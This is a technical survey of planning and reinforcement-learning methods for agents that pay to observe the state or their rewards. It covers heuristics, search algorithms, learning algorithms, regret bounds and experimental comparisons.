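The first term covers the case where the agent carries on for another step, and the second the case where it pays to see the current state and picks a new action. This is a system of quasi-variational inequalities. The value of each situation is at least as high as both terms and equal to one of them, and the value of looking depends on the same unknown function v. In the 2025 version of their paper, Reisinger and Tam solve the system numerically with a penalty scheme, which replaces the inequalities with a large penalty for violating them.

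### How hard the general problem is

For general POMDPs, no known algorithm finds the best policy quickly in every case. *Approximation Algorithms for Solving Cost Observable Markov Decision Processes*, which separates actions that change the world from actions that observe it, notes that even finding a close approximation to the best policy is NP-hard. For an unlimited horizon, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy achieves more than a given value.

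Discounting makes approximation possible because the agent can ignore rewards beyond some future point, where they add little to the total. But the number of possible histories up to that point can still be enormous.

Exact measurements don't make planning easier in the worst case. If the fee is higher than anything the agent could gain by measuring, the agent has to choose a long series of actions without observing, and the undecidability proof covers agents that never observe. Measurements make planning easier mainly when the fee is low enough for the agent to measure regularly, because it then only has to plan the short stretches between measurements.

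Planners can also exploit other kinds of structure. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) gives a planning method for a restricted class of POMDPs. The method's running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The planner stores the current stage, a short stretch of recent actions and observations, and a set of weights rounded to a grid, instead of a full belief. It needs only finitely many of these summaries, and the rounding error stays bounded.

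### Act, then measure

Krale and colleagues propose an act-then-measure heuristic for problems with exact measurements. The agent first chooses a control action as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, then decides whether a measurement is worth its cost.

For the control action, the planner solves the ordinary MDP, in which the agent always sees the state for free. This gives Q_MDP(s, a), the value of taking a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The agent picks the action with the highest average value under its belief:

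Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a)

The agent averages over every state it considers possible now, so it accounts for its current uncertainty and ignores only the uncertainty it will face later.

It then calculates the measuring value of the chosen action:

MV(b, a) = −c + γ Σₛ′ bₐ(s′) [max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s′, a*)]

Here a* is the best single choice for the next step if the agent doesn't measure, and max Q(s′, ·) is the value of the best choice if it knows the state is s′. Q is calculated as if the agent continues to follow the heuristic and pays for later measurements. The agent measures if MV is at least 0.

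Suppose the agent knows that the machine worked in the last period, so p is now 0.1. Without an inspection, the best choice is to run it. If the machine is broken, repairing it would be worth 4.8 more than running it, with 3 gained in this period and 1.8 saved on the next repair. Ignoring discounting, the measuring value is 0.1 × 4.8 − 0.3 = 0.18, so the agent inspects.

Calculating the exact Q for every belief that may follow can take too long. A planner can use Q_MDP for these beliefs too, but Krale and colleagues expect this to overstate the measuring value and lead to unnecessary measurements.

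They also prove a limit on what the heuristic can lose. Compared with the best possible policy, the loss is at most the fee paid at every step, discounted:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

The proof compares the heuristic with a policy that always measures:

1. If measurements were free, always measuring and taking the best MDP action would be optimal. This policy would earn at least as much as the best policy earns when measurements cost c.
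2. When it has to pay, the always-measuring policy loses exactly c at every step, which adds up to c/(1 − γ).
3. The heuristic selects control actions in the same way as that policy, and it makes the best measurement choices available for those actions. It therefore earns at least as much as always measuring.

An example shows that the limit can't be lowered. From the starting state, one action leads to a safe state where the agent never needs to measure. The other leads to one of two states that look alike but call for different actions. Both give slightly more reward than the safe state if the agent knows which one it is in. The heuristic treats the state as known after the first step, so the agent takes the second action. It then has to measure at every step, and because the extra reward is tiny, it loses almost exactly c/(1 − γ).

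Avalos and colleagues give a milder example. One action leads to a reward of 10 if the agent requests the state twice, or 5 if it never does. Another leads to a reward of 9 after one request. If each request costs 2, the first action is worth 6 and the second 7. An agent that assumes requests are free compares 10 with 9 and wrongly picks the first. This choice is a mistake only if the fee is between 1 and 4. The first action is best below 1 because the extra request is worth making, and above 4 because the agent does better with no requests at all.

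The bound is weaker when the horizon is long. On the frozen lake, where c is 0.05 and γ is 0.95, it equals 1, the whole reward for reaching the goal. The heuristic loses nothing if every action has a predictable result and the agent knows where it starts, and little if fees are small compared with the rewards.

### When the control action determines what the agent sees

The heuristic works as well as it does because the agent can buy an exact observation whatever control action it takes. In many systems, however, the control action determines how much the agent learns. For example, a louder sonar ping returns a clearer echo. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) show how badly an agent can do in such a system if it plans without considering what it will learn later (*Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*).

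In this model, the state x is a number that random disturbances keep changing, and the controller tries to keep a running cost low that depends on x and on its action u. After acting, the controller observes u × C × x plus noise, where C is a constant. A large action therefore gives a clear reading of the state, while an action of 0 gives only noise.

Engineers often use certainty-equivalent control, which acts as if the current estimate of the state were correct. This is optimal in the classical version of the problem, where the action doesn't affect the quality of observations. Here the action does affect it, so the controller can get stuck with a bad estimate. If the estimate is close to 0, the controller does almost nothing and therefore gets little information about the state, so the estimate stays close to 0 while the true state keeps changing.

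Maynard-Zhang and colleagues use a number q for how strongly the information gained under certainty-equivalent control feeds into the next estimate. They compare each policy with the best plan that fixes all its actions in advance and ignores observations. Over a run of T steps, they find:

| Strength of information | Certainty-equivalent control | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|
| q below q₁ | Bounded advantage | Bounded advantage |
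| q between q₂ and q₃ | Bounded advantage | Advantage grows in proportion to T |
| q above q₄ | Advantage grows in proportion to T | Advantage grows in proportion to T |

The middle row covers a wide range. If the state keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next without control, and 50% under the ideal controller with full information, the paper's formulas give q₂ as about 0.13 and q₃ as 0.75. The proofs don't establish how well certainty-equivalent control performs between q₃ and q₄ (about 3.3 in this example). In the paper's simulations, its advantage appears only around q₄.

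A simple change avoids the trap. The controller normally follows certainty-equivalent control, but it adds a fixed push to its action if three conditions hold:

- It hasn't done so recently.
- Its estimate is close to 0.
- Its uncertainty is close to what it would be without any observations.

This probe carries a penalty because it isn't the best action for the estimated state. But it gives the controller a clear reading and moves its estimate away from 0, so its ordinary actions become informative again. The gain from each step is the value of the reduced uncertainty minus the penalty, which plays the same role as the fee c. When q is small, the penalty is larger than the value of the reduced uncertainty.

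These results are for a one-dimensional state and a controller that knows how the system works. They still show that an agent can't always wait to gather information until after it has chosen its control action.

### Searching a graph instead of a tree

A planner with a model of the world and about a second to plan usually searches forward from its current belief. Standard search methods work badly when measurements carry a penalty. In an appendix, Krale and colleagues describe two problems they had with POMCP, a popular planner that estimates the value of an action by simulating random continuations. The random continuations include many useless measurements, and their penalties make every action look worse than it is. POMCP also treats moving with a measurement and moving without one as unrelated actions, so it has to sample them separately even though they have the same effect on the world.

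Avalos and colleagues deal with another problem, the size of the search tree. If the agent requests the state, each state it considers possible starts a new branch. With 20 possible states, 4 actions and 5 free signals, exploring one belief adds 420 nodes to the tree, compared with 20 if the agent can't request the state.

Most of this planning is repeated, because whenever a request reveals state s, the agent ends up certain of s, whatever it did before. The AEMS-SR planner therefore stores that belief only once and links every request that reveals s to it. This turns the tree into a graph that can contain loops. The planner doesn't merge other identical beliefs, because it would have to compare each new belief with all the existing ones.

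AEMS-SR keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each belief and repeats three steps until its time runs out:

1. For each unexplored belief at the edge of the graph, it multiplies the gap between the bounds by the discounted probability of getting there, added up over all paths. Loops make the number of paths infinite, but the sum reduces to a set of linear equations with one unknown for each state.
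2. It explores the belief with the largest product, since that one contributes most to the uncertainty about the current decision.
3. It passes the improved bounds back through the graph.

The agent then takes the option with the highest lower bound. Avalos and colleagues prove that, given enough time, the planner comes within any chosen distance ε of the best value, but their guarantee doesn't specify how much time is enough.

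It also requires valid upper bounds, and some standard ones fail once the agent can buy information. Suppose the state is random at every step, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1. One common bound, the fast informed bound, gives later steps a value of 0 because an agent without information can only guess. But an agent that pays 0.1 to see the state earns 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 18 when γ = 0.95. Avalos and colleagues correct the bound by including the option to request an observation.

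They tested the planner on two problems. In RobotDelivery, a robot collects packages from the ends of several corridors and receives a reward of 1 for each delivery. New packages may first spend time in a waiting area, so a request made too early is wasted. In Tag, the agent chases a moving target. Each request subtracts 0.1 from the reward in RobotDelivery and 1 in Tag. The table shows average returns with one second per decision. AEMS is the same kind of search without the graph. In the last column, the planner also improves its stored bounds as it goes.

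| Problem | POMCP | AEMS | AEMS-SR | AEMS-SR with improving bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, 3 corridors | 0.97 | 0.98 | 2.50 | 2.03 |
| Delivery, 5 corridors | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.45 | 2.21 |
| Delivery, 7 corridors | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 2.16 |
| Tag | −17.47 | −5.35 | −4.50 | −4.53 |

A return just below 1 in the delivery problem means the robot left the room immediately without delivering anything. With three corridors, AEMS explored 152 beliefs per decision and AEMS-SR about 20,000, which explains most of the difference. With seven corridors, the robot made deliveries only when the planner used the graph and also improved its bounds.

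Tighter bounds didn't always lead to better decisions. With three corridors, improving the bounds closed 79% of the initial gap instead of 44%, but the return fell from 2.50 to 2.03. In that version, a planner with a tenth of a second per decision got a return of 2.33, more than a planner with a full second.

Avalos and colleagues designed RobotDelivery because in many existing test problems a single request permanently removes the uncertainty. The graph should help most in problems like the machine, where the agent has to request observations repeatedly.

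### Recent planners

*Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) also uses graphs instead of trees, for POMDPs in general. Several planners from 2026 instead simplify the decision of when to observe.

In *When and Which Sensor to Observe?* (2026), a monitor tracks a changing source through several sensors and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. At each step, it considers every belief it could reach within that horizon, uses an approximate cost for everything beyond it, and finds the sequence of choices with the lowest expected cost. It carries out only the first choice, then plans again. A short horizon can be enough. For the machine with a fee of 0.3, looking two periods ahead gives the correct lower threshold of 0.0625, because the second period includes the postponed repair bill.

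In *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026), the designer decides once, before the agent starts, which states the agent will be able to recognise. The designer can afford only a few sensors and wants to keep the agent's expected cost below a limit. No algorithm can solve the general problem, so the paper considers only agents that react to their current observation and remember nothing else. It then treats sensor placement and the agent's responses as unknown parameters of a single Markov chain. Choosing the sensors in advance suits those that are expensive to install but cheap to read.

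*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) schedules observations according to whether an action can be undone. A large AI model proposes actions for a rover, and a separate program checks them. If an action can't be undone and some of its preconditions haven't been confirmed, the program finds the set of observations that uses the fewest resources while checking all of those preconditions before their deadlines. Before the rover cuts a cable, for instance, the program might require it to confirm that the cable is the right one and carries no current. If an observation itself needs preparation, such as driving to a better viewpoint, the program gives the AI model that task first. For reversible actions, the rover may rely on an unverified assumption once, but it has to check before relying on it again.

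This rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody can estimate them well. But the rover therefore makes the same observations whether a precondition is 50% or 99.9% likely to hold. That is reasonable if a mistake would end the mission, but for smaller losses the rover would often do better to weigh the value of a measurement against the resources it uses.

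## How can an agent learn when to observe if it does not know how the world works?

The planners in the last section knew the transition probabilities. Suppose instead that an agent doesn't know how often its machine breaks, and starts out believing that it never does. Inspections then seem worthless, so the agent never inspects and never finds out that it is wrong. An agent that overestimates the risk, believing the machine breaks every other period, does inspect, keeps finding the machine working, and soon corrects its belief.

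A learner therefore needs exploratory measurements, which improve its model, as well as exploitative ones, which improve its next action. Overvaluing measurements at the start is also safer than undervaluing them. Most of the algorithms below start by measuring more than their current model justifies, and they differ mainly in how they stop doing so. All of the algorithms use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Its experience usually comes in episodes, each a fresh run of the task.

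### Why AMRL-Q ends by never measuring

AMRL-Q, which Bellinger and colleagues proposed in 2020, extends a standard method called Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state and adjusts one entry after every step. AMRL-Q has two entries for each control action, one with a measurement and one without. It also counts the transitions it has measured, which gives it estimates of the transition probabilities. When it doesn't measure, it uses these estimates to guess the next state s′ and carries on as if the guess were correct. The update after each step is:

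Q(s, ⟨a, m⟩) ← (1 − α) Q(s, ⟨a, m⟩) + α [r − C(m) + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

Here r is the reward, and the learning rate α sets how far one step moves the entry. The agent usually picks the pair with the highest value but occasionally picks a random one. Entries for pairs that include a measurement start slightly higher, typically at 0.1 instead of 0, so the agent measures often at first.

This head start disappears once the estimated transition probabilities are accurate. Guessed states then follow the same distribution as measured ones, so r + γ max Q(s′, ·) has the same average for both entries. Only C(m) still differs, so the entry with a measurement settles exactly c below the one without. As Krale and colleagues point out, AMRL-Q therefore always stops measuring eventually, apart from its random choices. Because it treats a guessed state as a known one, its value for measuring in effect subtracts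 c but leaves out the benefit of knowing the state.

Bellinger and colleagues presented the shift away from measuring as a success, which it was in the predictable worlds they mainly tested. In a chain of states where every move succeeds, the agent replaced all its measurements with its own estimates in fewer than 30 episodes. On a predictable 8 × 8 frozen lake, ordinary Q-learning, which measures at every step, averaged 14 steps and therefore 14 measurements per episode. Their agent took more steps, 18.5, but made only 10.5 measurements.

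On a slippery lake, the researchers had to raise the starting values from 0.1 to 10, ten times the reward for reaching the goal, to keep the agent measuring until its model was reliable. This only postpones the problem, because the agent still can't predict where each move will take it, even after it has learned the exact probability of slipping.

### Observing before planning, or while planning

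Nam and colleagues avoid this by leaving the decision about when to measure to a POMDP planner. Their first method, observe-before-planning, has three stages:

1. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent pays to observe at every step, while an exploration algorithm steers it towards actions and states it has rarely tried.
2. It estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from what it saw.
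3. It gives these estimates to the planner, which decides from then on when a measurement is worth its fee.

This works because paying to observe changes only what the agent sees. When the agent measures a transition in the first stage, it also learns what the same action does without the measurement, so it never has to learn about the two versions of an action separately.

The second method, observe-while-planning, uses the planner from the first episode onward and improves the model along the way. The agent can update the model only when it happens to observe twice in a row, because each update requires the state both before and after an action.

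Nam and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated patient with sepsis. The simulator has 720 states, which combine heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose levels. At each of up to five steps, the agent chooses any combination of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and ventilation. It receives a reward of 1 if the patient is discharged, 0 if the patient dies and 0.25 otherwise. The table shows average returns after 2,000 training episodes. Observe-before-planning and the learner that always observes used the first 1,000 episodes to explore.

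| Method | Fee of 0.05 | Fee of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observe before planning | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Observe while planning | 0.625 | 0.602 |
| General POMDP learner | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Always observe | 0.638 | 0.492 |

Only observe-before-planning did better than 0.693, the return from keeping the patient alive but in hospital for all five steps. Its return was slightly higher at the higher fee, but the difference is within the noise, since the researchers trained each method only three times.

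The table leaves out the cost of learning. With a fee of 0.1, the exploration stage cost up to 0.5 per episode in fees alone, and the two methods that learned as they went earned more during that stage. Whether exploring first is worthwhile depends on how many episodes follow. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores these costs. They add that experimenting with treatments on real intensive-care patients may be unethical, and suggest learning from records of past treatment instead.

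### Dyna-ATMQ and its measurement quota

Krale and colleagues replace the separate exploration stage with a quota for each action in each state. Their algorithm, Dyna-ATMQ, chooses a control action a with the act-then-measure heuristic, then measures if at least one of two conditions holds:

- The agent is certain that it is in state s, and it has recorded fewer than N transitions for action a in state s.
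- The measuring value of a is at least 0.

The first condition produces exploratory measurements and the second exploitative ones. In the experiments, N was 20. Like observe-while-planning, the algorithm records a transition only if the states before and after it are both known. It estimates P(s′ | s, a) as the share of recorded transitions from s under a that led to s′, after adding the same small initial count for every state.

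The quota has no effect on actions the agent never tries, so the algorithm also makes unfamiliar actions look attractive. It initially values every action at the highest possible reward, then removes this bonus in equal steps over the first 20 recorded transitions.

After each real step, the agent also makes 25 practice updates using its learned model. "Dyna" in the name refers to these updates, and the version without them is called ATMQ. Practice helps because the value of measuring depends on what the agent would do if it knew the state, which may include actions it rarely takes.

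The quota does not depend on the fee or the stakes. On a 4 × 4 lake with four actions and a fee of 0.05, the fees for filling it completely would total up to 64 times the reward for reaching the goal. Much of that total could go on cells that a sensible route never crosses. Krale and colleagues suggest that later algorithms should take more account of the model's uncertainty.

### The 2023 comparison

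Krale and colleagues first compared the algorithms on a problem small enough to solve by hand. In the start state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise. Taking the same action again ends the episode, with a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. A different action always returns the agent to the start state. The agent can't tell the good state from the bad one unless it measures.

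An agent that never measures takes the first action twice and earns p on average. An agent that measures can return to the start whenever it finds itself in the bad state, so it always gets the reward of 1 eventually. It needs 1/p attempts on average and pays c for each, so without discounting it earns 1 − c/p. Measuring is at least as good if:

1 − c/p ≥ p, or c ≤ p(1 − p)

The break-even fee is the probability of the bad state, 1 − p, times the value of a fresh start, p. With p = 0.8, measuring is worthwhile for fees up to 0.16. The table gives the average return, followed by the average number of measurements per episode.

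| Fee | Best possible | Observe before planning | AMRL-Q | Dyna-ATMQ | ATMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 (1.25) | 0.94 (1.18) | 0.82 (0) | 0.93 (1.34) | 0.94 (1.30) |
| 0.10 | 0.88 (1.25) | 0.81 (0) | 0.80 (0) | 0.86 (1.14) | 0.76 (0.50) |
| 0.20 | 0.80 (0) | 0.79 (0) | 0.78 (0) | 0.82 (0.16) | 0.78 (0.11) |

AMRL-Q never measured, as expected from its update rule. The other algorithms measured when the fee was low, but all of them stopped at fees where measuring was still worthwhile. Krale and colleagues suspect that small errors in the learned values caused this. Discounting may also have contributed. The limit of 0.16 was calculated without discounting, but the algorithms used γ = 0.95, which lowers the break-even fee to γ³p(1 − p), or about 0.14. Discounting can't explain why observe-before-planning had already stopped measuring at a fee of 0.10.

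Each return is an average over the last 50 episodes of each of five training runs. For rewards of 0 or 1, the standard error is about 0.025, which explains how Dyna-ATMQ could score above the best possible value at a fee of 0.20. The differences at that fee therefore mean little.

The second test used a 4 × 4 frozen lake with a fee of 0.05. On the semi-slippery version, where each move carries the agent one or two cells, the results were:

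| Algorithm | Return | Measurements per episode |
|---|---|---|
| ATMQ | 0.75 | 2.65 |
| Dyna-ATMQ | 0.65 | 2.95 |
| AMRL-Q | 0.41 | 0 |
| Observe before planning | 0.40 | 0 |

Adding the fees back shows that ATMQ reached the goal in about 88% of episodes and AMRL-Q in about 41%. The difference disappeared when moves were fully predictable, and every algorithm earned 1.00 without measuring. It also disappeared on the standard slippery lake, where a move may go sideways and no algorithm earned more than 0.04.

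The grids were small, and there were only five runs. On larger semi-slippery lakes, the returns of both act-then-measure learners fell quickly, but they stayed above zero on much larger grids than AMRL-Q's did. Observe-before-planning was too slow to run on these larger lakes. Its poor result on the small lake may be due more to its planner, POMCP, which handles paid measurements poorly, than to how it learns.

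### Newer planners and learners

A learner with a separate exploration stage can use any planner afterwards. *MDPs with a State Sensing Cost* (Kapoor and Nair, 2025) proposes one called SPI, which starts from a policy of always measuring and looks for measurements to drop. From each known state, SPI checks whether taking one action blind and measuring after the next would be better than measuring straight away. If so, it adds the blind action and repeats the check from the resulting belief. When another blind action no longer helps, it checks whether the whole sequence improves on the current policy. It repeats this process for every state until the gains become negligible.

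SPI adds a blind action only if that action helps by itself, so it can miss a longer sequence of blind actions that helps only as a whole. In numerical tests that included a healthcare problem, SPI still consistently did better than general POMDP solvers. Kapoor and Nair also show how to calculate, from the model, a fee below which the agent should always measure. If a learner's model has errors, the fee it calculates may be wrong too.

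Unlike Dyna-ATMQ, the health-app algorithm of Gao and colleagues learns about transitions from the stretches between measurements. It maintains many possible histories of the user's hidden states and, for each one, draws transition probabilities that fit it. Histories that agree with the free signals, such as the user's unprompted activity, gain weight. When a survey reveals the true state, histories that made this state unlikely lose weight, so the agent can learn about several earlier days from one survey.

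This algorithm also works without a quota. It draws a random set of values from those that are plausible given its data, then acts as if they were correct. While the data leave the value of surveys uncertain, some draws will make sending one look worthwhile. As the algorithm gathers more data, the draws become more alike and it experiments less and less.

In the HeartSteps simulation, Dyna-ATMQ generally earned less reward than this algorithm. Gao and colleagues explain that Dyna-ATMQ has to sort continuous quantities into a few categories, so it can't detect small changes. The test also didn't suit Dyna-ATMQ because the algorithm assumes a fee at the time of measurement, while the harm from surveys comes later.

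### Neural networks and stale observations

A table can't list every position and speed of a moving object. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates values for states it has never seen. Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make standard algorithms of this kind work with paid observations by changing the environment instead of the algorithm:

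- The agent chooses a pair, consisting of a control action and whether to measure.
- If it doesn't measure, the environment returns the last measured state again.
- An extra number, or flag, is 1 if the observation is fresh and 0 if it is stale.
- The environment subtracts a fee from the reward for each measurement.

In one test, Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps and earns 1 per step. A standard network learned to balance the pole while measuring every second step. When each measurement reduced the return by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, the network's typical best returns were 190, 180 and 170. An agent that balanced perfectly but measured every step would get 180, 160 and 140.

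The network measured equally often at all three fees because it had no memory. If its input is an old state with a stale flag and it doesn't measure, its next input is identical, so it keeps not measuring until the episode ends. It can therefore skip one measurement at a time or stop measuring for good, but it can't wait five steps and then measure again. In another test, Lunar Lander, the network measured every other step in the middle of the flight and stopped measuring near the ground.

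A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, removes this limit. On Cartpole with a fee of 0.3, it needed only a few measurements per episode, but its results varied widely between runs in the harder tests.

In their 2023 paper, Bellinger and colleagues instead have the agent choose a control action and how many times to repeat it, then measure after the last repetition. On Cartpole, the agent learned to apply each action three times before measuring, so it made about 70 decisions in 200 steps. Because every sequence ends with a measurement, the agent can't permanently stop measuring, as the earlier type of agent often did when it expected to succeed. In the video game Pong, the earlier agent generally lost the match if that expectation was wrong.

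The agent that repeats actions didn't always measure less often than the earlier agent. On Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm over a line, it took 0.45 steps without measuring for each step it measured, while the earlier agent took 1.03.

The 2023 experiments also replaced the fee with a bonus for each step without a measurement. Unlike a fee, this bonus can reward an agent for delaying. On Lunar Lander, the earlier agent landed successfully less often but scored slightly higher, because it flew for longer and collected more bonuses.

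Nam and colleagues built a deep-learning version of observe-while-planning that represents the agent's belief as a set of possible states. When the agent observes, all of these move to the observed state; otherwise, a learned transition model spreads them out. On Cartpole and a simulated mountain hike, this agent found a better policy than a general POMDP learner in roughly half the training time. A learner that always observed learned faster on the hike, but its final policy was worse.

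### Why optional measurements make learning easier

The number of samples needed to learn in a general POMDP can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, suppose a lock has two buttons and opens only after the correct sequence of 20 presses, and any wrong press resets it without any signal. An agent that can't see its progress may have to try about a million sequences. If it can pay to observe its progress, it makes at most one mistake at each position, or 20 in total. Once it knows the sequence, it can open the lock without observing.

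Gao and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. They use a condition that Qinghua Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, which requires every hidden state to have a distinguishable effect on what the agent can observe over a few steps. The check uses a matrix with a column for each state and a row for each short sequence of actions and observations. Each entry is the probability of those observations if the agent starts in that state and takes those actions. If no column is close to a mixture of the others, a known algorithm needs only polynomially many samples.

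An agent that has the option of an exact measurement can always tell the states apart. When it measures, each state produces its own observation with probability 1, so no mixture of other states can produce the same result. Nam and colleagues had pointed out that earlier guarantees didn't apply to paid observations, because an agent that doesn't measure sees the same blank in every state. The newer condition does cover them, because it only requires that some available action tells the states apart.

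The proof covers problems with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, where the reward depends only on what the agent sees for free. It does not cover HeartSteps, because the reward in HeartSteps is the user's hidden commitment.

A polynomial can still be enormous. Nam and colleagues prove that observe-before-planning comes within ε of the best possible return after a number of episodes that grows at most as:

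S⁵A²H⁵R³ ÷ ε³

Here S is the number of states, A the number of action pairs, H the number of steps and R the largest reward. For the sepsis simulator with ε = 0.1, the bound is more than 10²³ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiment used 1,000 episodes for exploration. Because the bound covers the worst possible world, it shows how the difficulty grows but is little help in estimating how much data a particular problem needs.

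### Learning when actions trigger observations

*Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* extends the theory to settings where each action has its own probability of revealing the next state. Paid observation is a special case in which every action has two versions, one that never reveals the next state and one that always reveals it but gives c less reward.

As with paid measurements, the agent can plan its actions up to the next observation in advance. Each planned sequence of actions then counts as a single step in a new, fully observed problem. But there are infinitely many action sequences to evaluate. The paper assumes that transitions and rewards depend linearly on d known features of the state and action, and proves that the value of any sequence is then a weighted sum of 2d features. The agent only has to estimate the 2d weights, which it can do by regression.

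The paper measures performance by regret, the total reward the agent loses relative to the best policy under the same limits on observation. Over K episodes, regret grows at most as √(K d³/(1 − γ)³), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known rate for agents that see every state. Missing observations can still reduce reward, because the best policy under these limits may itself collect much less than one that sees every state.

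The bound also leaves out the learning the agent must do first to estimate the features of action sequences accurately. This requires exploratory transitions in which the agent sees the next state, and the number the proof requires grows with K². The agent therefore still has to observe a lot early on, as in observe-before-planning, although it can reuse the results if the rewards change. The proof also assumes that the agent can find the best of infinitely many sequences. In the experiments, it chose from 1,012 simple repeating patterns and knew the features exactly.

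Those experiments used two chains of six states in which a current pushes the agent. In RiverSwim, the large reward is at the upstream end, so swimming upstream is the best action everywhere. The agent learned this faster when observations were rarer, because it committed to longer sequences of actions and so explored further upstream. In RiverBalance, the reward is in the middle, so the right direction depends on where the agent is, and more frequent observations led to higher rewards.

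All actions in these tests had the same chance of revealing the state, so the agent couldn't choose when to observe. The tests show how the value of frequent observation depends on the task, but not how well the algorithm decides when to observe. A 2026 conference talk on *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* lists three extensions for future work: observations that arrive late, chances of observation that depend on the state, and a fixed budget for sensing.

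## What changes when the agent pays for feedback on its reward?

So far the agent has mostly paid to find out the state of the world, but it can know the state and still not know how well it is doing. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a trial of two cheap medical treatments in which doctors have to judge whether each patient's treatment worked, at a cost of £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients the two treatments look almost equally good, and the researchers have to decide whether another result is worth £5,000.

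Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) set out the general problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a workshop in 2016. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay a query cost c to see the reward immediately. It earns the reward either way, so a harmful action always counts against it. The agent can ask only about the action it is taking now, not about past or hypothetical ones.

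### How a query cost raises regret

The simplest version is a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. In each of n rounds, the agent picks one of several options, or arms. Each arm pays random rewards with a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. Let μ* be the average of the best arm and Rₜ the reward in round t, and let mₜ be 1 if the agent queries and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's regret is:

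E[Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + c·mₜ)]

The agent therefore adds to its regret both by choosing worse arms and by paying for queries.

Suppose two arms have average rewards that differ by Δ. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, the agent loses at most Δ per observation, by playing the worse arm, so its total loss is about 1/Δ. If the agent has to pay c for each observation, it loses c even when it plays the better arm, and the total is about c/Δ². In both cases, the agent can instead pick an arm without finding out which is better, but it loses nΔ over n rounds if it picks the worse one.

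The hardest gap is the one at which finding out costs as much as picking the wrong arm:

- With free rewards, 1/Δ = nΔ, so Δ = 1/n^(1/2) and the regret is about n^(1/2).
- With paid rewards, c/Δ² = nΔ, so Δ = (c/n)^(1/3) and the regret is about c^(1/3) n^(2/3).

Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds is about 1,000 when the agent observes its rewards for free and about 10,000 when it pays a fee of 1 for each reward it observes.

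Krueger and colleagues take the n^(2/3) rate from the theory of partial monitoring, which studies learning from incomplete feedback. In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) add the fee to this rate, proving that no algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than c^(1/3) n^(2/3), where c is the fee and n is the length of the run. A fee eight times as high therefore doubles this lower bound, and a run eight times as long quadruples it.

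These rates describe arms that are almost equally good. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) shows that if one arm is clearly best, regret grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Each worse arm adds regret in proportion to (Δ + c)/Δ², where Δ is how much worse it is than the best arm and c is the cost of a query. For an arm that is 0.1 worse, this ratio is 10 if queries are free and 110 if each costs 1.

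### Why the agent should query first and then stop

If the agent doesn't query in this round, it will know no more in the next one and have fewer rounds left to use anything it learns. A query that isn't worth its fee now will therefore be worth even less later. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the best strategy is to query for a number of rounds and then never again.

Schur and colleagues prove that the agent loses nothing by making all its queries first and then repeating one action. Any policy that mixes queried and unqueried rounds can be rearranged so that the queried rounds come first, in their original order. In the remaining rounds, the agent repeats one action picked at random from the policy's unqueried actions. The queries give the same information as before, because the arms' averages don't change and unqueried rounds teach the agent nothing. The rearranged policy therefore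 has the same expected regret.

The main difference from paying to see the state is that the agent can learn a fixed reward function once and use it for the rest of the run. An inspection of a machine goes out of date, so the agent has to keep inspecting.

The proof no longer works if the rewards change. If bacteria become resistant to one of the treatments in the trial, an agent that has stopped querying won't detect it. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) covers a setting where an adversary may choose the rewards, and its algorithm can pay for observations throughout the run.

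### Why standard exploration rules never query

Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, choosing the action that would be best if each uncertain reward were as high as the evidence allows. Thompson sampling instead acts on a random draw of plausible rewards, much as the health-app algorithm of Gao and colleagues acts on a random draw of transition probabilities. An agent can use either method to choose which arm to try, but not to decide when to query. Schulze and Evans explain that an agent that treats its rewards as known has no reason to pay to see them.

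The health-app algorithm still sends surveys because it is uncertain about the user's current mood as well as about how moods change.

Ordinary Q-learning learns not to query, for the same reason that AMRL-Q stops measuring.

The agent cannot score each arm separately and pick the highest score, because the choice between two arms can depend on the value of a third. An exact solution exists for rewards of 0 or 1, but computing it with K arms means considering on the order of n^(2K) situations. Myopic rules, which look only one step ahead, stop paying for feedback too early because one more result rarely changes which arm looks best.

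### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many queries in a row it would take to change the agent's mind about the best arm. They call this number m̂ and calculate it as:

m̂ = max{1, ⌈2 minᵢ ((Tᵢ + 1) Δ̂ᵢ)²⌉}

Here Tᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried arm i, and Δ̂ᵢ is how far the arm seems to fall short of the best one. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The agent queries if and only if:

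c·m̂ < α × (expected regret from committing to the current best arm now)

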